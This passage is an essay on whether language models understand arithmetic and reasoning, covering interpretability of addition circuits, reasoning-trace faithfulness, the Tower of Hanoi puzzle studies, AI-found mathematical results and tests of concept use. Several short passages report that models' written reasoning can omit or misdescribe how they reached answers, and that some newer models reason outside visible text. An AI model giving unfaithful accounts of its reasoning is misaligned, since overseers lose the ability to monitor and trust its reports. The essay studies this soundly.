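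A model could reuse a flawed set of heuristics, so reuse alone doesn't show that the shared method is an algorithm. The shortcut adder, for example, would make the same mistakes with hours as with plain numbers. But the groups of neurons share a pattern as well as a use, which makes it more likely that a short description covers them all.

Llama is less reliable at converting the sum to a month. It correctly answered 82% of the questions about moving forward by up to 12 months, and most of its errors on months, weekdays and hours came when the answer passed the end of the cycle. It failed on questions such as "twenty months after October", but patching showed that in 63% of these failures it had computed the correct sum (30 in this example). It also could not do modular arithmetic with 12 when asked directly. A person who understood why 14 means February would probably not have this difficulty.

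### One mechanism or several?

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. If a neuron responds to sums that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic, Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe its activity as a wave with period 5, and Feucht and colleagues would place it in a group of neurons that together represent the sum's position on a circle. All these descriptions can be true at once. Similarly, one formula described all the neurons in the small networks, even though each neuron alone was very poor at addition.

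Nikankin and colleagues show that simple rules, added up in no particular order, explain most of the model's accuracy. Rules added up this way can also produce the carries of an exact adder, so this result doesn't settle whether the rules form an algorithm. The model's mistakes don't settle it either, because a noisy version of the clock method would also make mistakes.

Some neurons in Llama 3 fit the helix better than others. One addition neuron most strongly favours answers such as 63, 163, 263 and 363, which repeat every 100, as a circle would require. Another favours only the numbers from 250 to 259. A third responds to subtractions whose result is divisible by 8, and no circle in the helix has a period of 8. Most plausibly, Llama has a shared core of circles for adding, along with other rules that don't follow the same pattern.

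A good way to test this would be to turn the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 by 180°, 72°, 36° and 3.6°, which corresponds to raising the sum by 1, and adjust the size to match. If one procedure reads the answer from the circles, every answer should rise by 1. If separate rules produce most of the answers, some answers should rise and others should stay the same or become nonsense. In a similar test, Feucht and colleagues set the circles to the position of a chosen sum, and the model's answers generally moved to that sum. But they had to make the signal ten times its normal strength, which suggests that other parts of the network also affect the answer.

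A second test would replace the neurons with a single short formula and check whether the model can still add. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of 4,587 neurons in GPT-J with fitted waves, and the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. But they fitted 27 numbers for each neuron, or about 124,000 in total, while a complete table of the sums they studied has only 10,000 entries. The fit shows that the neurons respond to the same kinds of waves, but not that a short rule generates them. If a formula fitted to a few neurons also predicted the rest, that would be much stronger evidence of an algorithm.

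Even a successful test might apply only to small numbers. GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100, so a method that works for two-digit numbers may not extend to three digits. Llama splits numbers above 1,000 into several tokens, so it needs a way to carry between them.

### How the choice of method affects the verdict

The 91% figure depends on what counts as a match between a neuron and a rule. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues compared the prompts that fit it with an equal number of prompts that activated the neuron most. They counted a match if the two sets overlapped by at least 60%. About half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron that ignored evenness would still overlap with that rule by about 50%. For rules about the last digit, the overlap expected by chance is only about 10%. The threshold is therefore much easier to meet for broad rules than for narrow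 ones. The researchers chose the 60% threshold by estimating errors by hand, since nobody knows the true labels.

The count of 28 neurons also depends on a threshold, because it includes only neurons whose output overlaps by more than 0.4 with the part of the activity that represents the sum. Feucht and colleagues think this threshold excludes some neurons with long periods, because when they kept only the 28, the model made most of its extra mistakes on pairs of large numbers.

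Researchers tend to find a list of rules when they study neurons one at a time, and geometry when they study directions in activation space. They actively debate whether neurons are the right units to study. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that they are, and that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, cites related work in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. If this is right, neurons are a sensible place to start.

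A model's accuracy at arithmetic depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-J got 23% of additions right in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which used bare sums with numbers up to 300. It got 80.5% right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, which used numbers below 100 and added the instruction "Output ONLY a number" because bare sums had given much worse results. Both groups studied mainly prompts that the models answered correctly, so their accounts of the weaker models mainly describe how those models succeed at a task they often get wrong. Short prompts also don't show what else the same components do, such as predicting the year of a journal volume.

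### The limits of reading large models

Adding two small numbers in one step is among the simplest things a language model does. Researchers can test every input against the right answer, and they can look for a procedure already worked out in small networks. But they still can't write down the complete procedure that any language model uses.

Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of its 2025 work that its method explains only part of what happens inside the model. The company's interpretability team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team now prioritizes work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes a similar move away from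 ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Cammarata thinks researchers gave up too early on studying networks directly, but calls this a working hypothesis.

The need to look inside models is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of its work doesn't appear in its text. The team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into words, though it doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Such a tool might show that a model represents the number 14 while answering a question about months. Researchers would still need experiments like those on Llama to find out how the model got 14 and whether the same method would work for other sums.

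## What reasoning models show by their discoveries, explanations and failures

Llama 3 had to do arithmetic in a single pass through its layers. The strongest current systems are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they usually take many passes. Outsiders mostly can't inspect the internals of these systems, so they have to rely on the problems the models solve, the explanations they give and the mistakes they make.

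### What written steps change

Every token a model writes becomes part of its input, so a later pass can start from the result of an earlier one. A network with a fixed number of layers can therefore carry out a procedure with thousands of steps. In written column addition, for example, each step only requires adding two digits and a carry, which a small lookup table can do.

Written steps also allow checking. A model whose first guess at 147 + 256 is 303 can go on to write that 140 + 250 is already 390, and start again. Suppose that 1% of its steps are wrong, and that a check catches 95% of the wrong steps without ever rejecting a right one. The model redoes any step that fails the check. If errors are independent, these are its chances of finishing without a mistake:

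| Steps | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 60% |

The steps and the checks could all be heuristics, but a check helps only if it fails on different inputs from the step it checks. The shortcut adder makes the same mistake every time it adds 147 and 256, so repeating the sum would not reveal the error.

We could therefore look for understanding in the network alone or in the whole process, including the text written so far. The choice resembles the dispute over the systems reply to Searle. A person who needs paper to multiply two long numbers can still understand multiplication, so it seems arbitrary to ignore a model's written work. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that such output counts as a kind of reasoning, though not a human-like one, and compares it to people's fast thinking.

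Ordinary software guides and checks the output of many leading AI systems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay from July 2026. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for instance, relies on Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean makes the combined system far more trustworthy than the model alone, so anyone making a claim about what "the AI" understands should specify whether they mean the model or the model plus the checker.

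### Do the steps produce the answer?

A model's written steps reveal its method only if it uses them to get the answer. Quanta Magazine describes several experiments that cast doubt on this:

- In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task.
- In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps.
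- In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

The last result also means that 40% to 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect. Dots can't replace every kind of step. They give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, but a dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. A long calculation in which each step depends on the one before needs results to be carried back this way.

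Researchers can test whether a model uses a written step by changing that step, much as they patch activations. For example, in a written solution of 147 + 256, they could change the carry into the hundreds from 1 to 0 and let the model continue. If it answers 303, it is using the written carry. If it still answers 403, it either found the hundreds digit in another way or noticed the error.

Even when a model's written reasoning steps affect its answer, they can leave out part of what led to it. This is the concern behind Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The written steps may also become less complete. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth" to do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps.

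### The collapse on larger puzzles

The best-known evidence that written reasoning breaks down is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

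The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each made 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. The ordinary versions of the same models did as well as the reasoning versions or better on small puzzles, but worse on medium ones. Both kinds fell to about zero on large puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks and began to fail at 8. Near the point of collapse, the models also started to write less, although they had most of their token allowance left. The collapse came at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution algorithm.

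A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly even if its method stays the same. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, it will finish the 5-disk puzzle in 73% of attempts, the 8-disk puzzle in 8% and the 10-disk puzzle almost never. The timing of the first mistake is harder to explain with a constant error rate. Claude's first error came after more than 100 moves with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12.

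Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply to Shojaee and colleagues written largely by Claude Opus, made three main objections. The first is decisive for part of the data. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and the puzzle has no solution if there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues counted these unsolvable cases as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) criticises the same mistake.

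Lawsen also argued that the models cut their answers short on purpose. In another user's replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues but that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. At about 10 tokens per move, the full list for 8 disks takes 2,550 tokens, and a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks. The models therefore had room to finish, as Lawsen accepts, and either stopped deliberately or misjudged how much room they had.

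Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, though there were few trials. The models could therefore produce the algorithm, but they may have memorised it, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. Also, the computer that runs the program generates the list of moves, which is the task the models had failed.

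The two sets of results fit together quite well. If the models already knew the algorithm but had difficulty carrying it out, it is not surprising that supplying it made no difference. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) accordingly describes the problem as an "agentic gap" rather than a limit on reasoning. The test in *LEAD* (2026) can locate the difficulty more exactly. The prompt contains the best strategy, and the model has to write both the move and the resulting position, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a good move carried out wrongly.

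The failures on small River Crossing puzzles are better evidence of heuristics. Claude failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 moves, and made mistakes as early as the fourth or fifth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer examples of this puzzle. Lawsen points out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search. That weakens the comparison between the puzzles, but a model that could search reliably should still have solved an 11-move puzzle.

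All the models in the Apple study are now old. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the results came from a quirk in how companies trained those models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem, but he gave no figures. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, and we wouldn't conclude that they didn't understand the rule. The study therefore shows that these models could not reliably carry out a long procedure in writing, but it doesn't establish a limit on reasoning models in general.

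### Discoveries in mathematics

Since then, AI systems have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every ε above zero. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved this, in a single attempt according to Quanta Magazine. A disproof has to show that, for some fixed ε above zero, arrangements with more than n^(1+ε) such pairs exist for arbitrarily large n, so a finite list of examples would not have been enough.

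The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, such as three polynomials in three variables that turn one point in space into another. It says that if a certain determinant of the polynomials' derivatives is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomials can reverse the map. By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

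A search has to focus on promising candidates, because there are too many possible maps to try them all. A map made of three polynomials of degree up to 6 in three variables has 252 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3^252, or about 10^120, maps.

In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. It runs in time proportional to the network's size and doesn't use randomness. This problem had also been open for decades. Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The reasoning model produced an algorithm in the strict sense, whatever mix of methods it used to find it.

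### What a correct proof can and can't show

These results rule out the crudest explanations of what the models do. The models can't have looked up the answers, because nobody had them. They also need more than rules for making text resemble a proof, because one wrong step can ruin a long argument. If fluid understanding means finding a new principle while working on a problem, as Beckmann and Queloz propose, a new proof is about the best possible behavioural evidence of it.

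But a correct proof doesn't show that the method that produced it is reliable. Suppose a system finds a proof in only 1 of every 1,000 attempts and a reliable checker rejects the rest. In 10,000 independent attempts, it has a 99.995% chance of succeeding at least once. Together, the system and its checker form an errorless heuristic, which returns either a valid proof or nothing. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a famous open problem would be remarkable, but a list of successes can't show how reliable the model is unless we also know how often it failed.

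Mathematicians also use analogy and experience to guess which approach might work, then check the guess with a proof. So using heuristics to search for a solution isn't evidence that a model lacks understanding.

Kambhampati is more skeptical. He told Quanta Magazine that his working hypothesis is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which is somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this account, the written steps help the model much as mumbling related words can jog a person's memory. This would explain why progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where training programs can automatically check answers and reward the steps that led to correct ones.

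The hypothesis fits the experiments with irrelevant steps well. What it excludes is less clear, because much human mathematics can also be described as combining known techniques in new ways. To be testable, the hypothesis would need to predict which new problems the models will fail on. One natural prediction is that they do badly on problems that resemble familiar ones but need a different method.

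Reading the model's own steps might help to settle this, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning. Although Bubeck says that anyone can look at the steps behind the unit distance proof, OpenAI published only a summary of them, which two experts rewrote with the help of another model.

We would learn more about what the model understands by questioning it than by reading its finished proof. An examiner could ask where the argument uses each assumption, or whether it still holds under a different way of measuring distance. Students can usually answer such questions if they have understood a proof, but often can't if they have only memorised it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that being right for the right reason matters because people need to trust these systems in areas where they can't check the answers.

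### Concepts that models can define but not use

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's explanation can be a misleading sign of what it has understood, because exams are designed around the mistakes people make, and a model may make different ones.

They call a set of questions a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must have understood the concept. Formally, an interpretation f labels every possible statement or example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. If F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually have, then S is a keystone when

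f in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S together imply f = f*.

For example, suppose pupils only ever get addition wrong by forgetting to carry. Then 47 + 38 is enough to test them, because a pupil who forgets to carry answers 75. The shortcut adder correctly answers 85 but still can't add. The test doesn't detect its mistake because that mistake is not in F_h. Mancoridis and colleagues call passing such a test without understanding "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

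"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they misused a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | about 27% |
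| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first row. The published figure for that row, 0.55, is double the raw figure, so that guessing equals 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

They also asked models to produce examples and then judge them in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in only about 2%. But DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the editing tasks, so a model's answers can be consistent but wrong.

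The study's main weakness is that no people took the tests. The researchers judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, yet teachers often meet students who can recite a definition but can't apply it. When the researchers required several correct applications as well as a definition, the models' later performance improved only modestly. This supports their view but doesn't replace testing people. Some failures may also have narrower causes. Models read tokens rather than sounds, which could make rhyming hard even for a model that understands what a rhyme is.

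### Right answers with the wrong rule

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, compared models with people on 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of the ARC test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers also asked solvers to state the rule, and sorted the rules into those the designers intended, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that were wrong.

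In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This shortcut fits all the examples but depends on an arbitrary numbering of the colours, and it failed on the new grid.

When o3 was given the grids as numbers and could use a programming tool, it solved 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, about 19% of Claude Sonnet 4's and about 7% of people's.

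The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, the figure would be about 26%, though this seems unlikely. People also saw pictures, while the models read numbers, and nobody has tested whether people given numbers would use similar shortcuts.

When the models received the puzzles as pictures, accuracy understated their competence instead of overstating it. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly, so it often identified the rule but failed to apply it.

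### Using one rule in five ways

A newer study, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), combines these two approaches and applies them to models from 2026. It tests whether models can use the rule behind each of 400 ARC puzzles in five ways: write it as a program, judge whether five pairs of grids follow it, make a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid. The table gives results for three of the five models.

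| Model | Ordinary ARC answer right | All five uses right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% |

Kimi K2.5 was the weakest of the five models on the ordinary test but did about as well as Claude on the harder one. So the ordinary score is a poor guide to how flexibly a model can use a rule.

Part of the drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that passed each of five independent tests 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. To allow for this, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and asked five more questions, either one of each kind or five of the same kind. The mixed questions exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for questions of the same kind, so variety helps only a little. On 50 new puzzles, no model got all five uses right more than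 8% of the time, although the models generally ran at low reasoning effort and no people attempted the full set of tasks.

Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer to another question about the same rule was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. Low agreement is expected here, since a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a right rule, but the result does show that most of these mistakes did not come from consistently following a different rule.

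*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply the same rule repeatedly. It introduced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved all ten grids in 23% of the puzzles and at least one in 93%, so it solved some but not all in about 70%. If it had either fully grasped each rule or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten in about 63% of the puzzles and none in the rest. The model must often have had a rule that was only partly right, or a correct rule that it couldn't apply reliably.

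The same model's activity did tend to group puzzles by the operation they required, such as recolouring or moving objects. At the best layer, two puzzles with the same operation were closer together than two with different operations in 73% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. Mondorf and colleagues note that they haven't shown the model uses this grouping. Researchers could test this by changing the activity and checking whether the model carries out a different operation.

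### Why a stated rule is weak evidence

In the ConceptARC study, the models' answers matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, which they take as a sign that the rules are a reasonable guide to how the models solved the puzzles. But different procedures often give the same answers. If the shortcut adder were labelled with a description of the school method of addition, its answers would match the label on 91% of three-digit sums even though the label described the wrong procedure.

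When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the standard method of carrying the one, but it had computed the sum a different way. The reverse can also happen, since people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar.

The rules that models state also vary between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran the same ConceptARC puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. A single explanation may describe one attempt at a puzzle, but it can't show that the model has a consistent way of solving it.

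A rule that a model writes down before it works on the grid could be better evidence, because the rule becomes input to later passes and can affect the answer. A researcher could test whether it does by changing "remove the top and bottom objects" to "remove the top object" partway through the model's written reasoning. If the bottom object then stays in the grid, the written rule helped to produce the answer.
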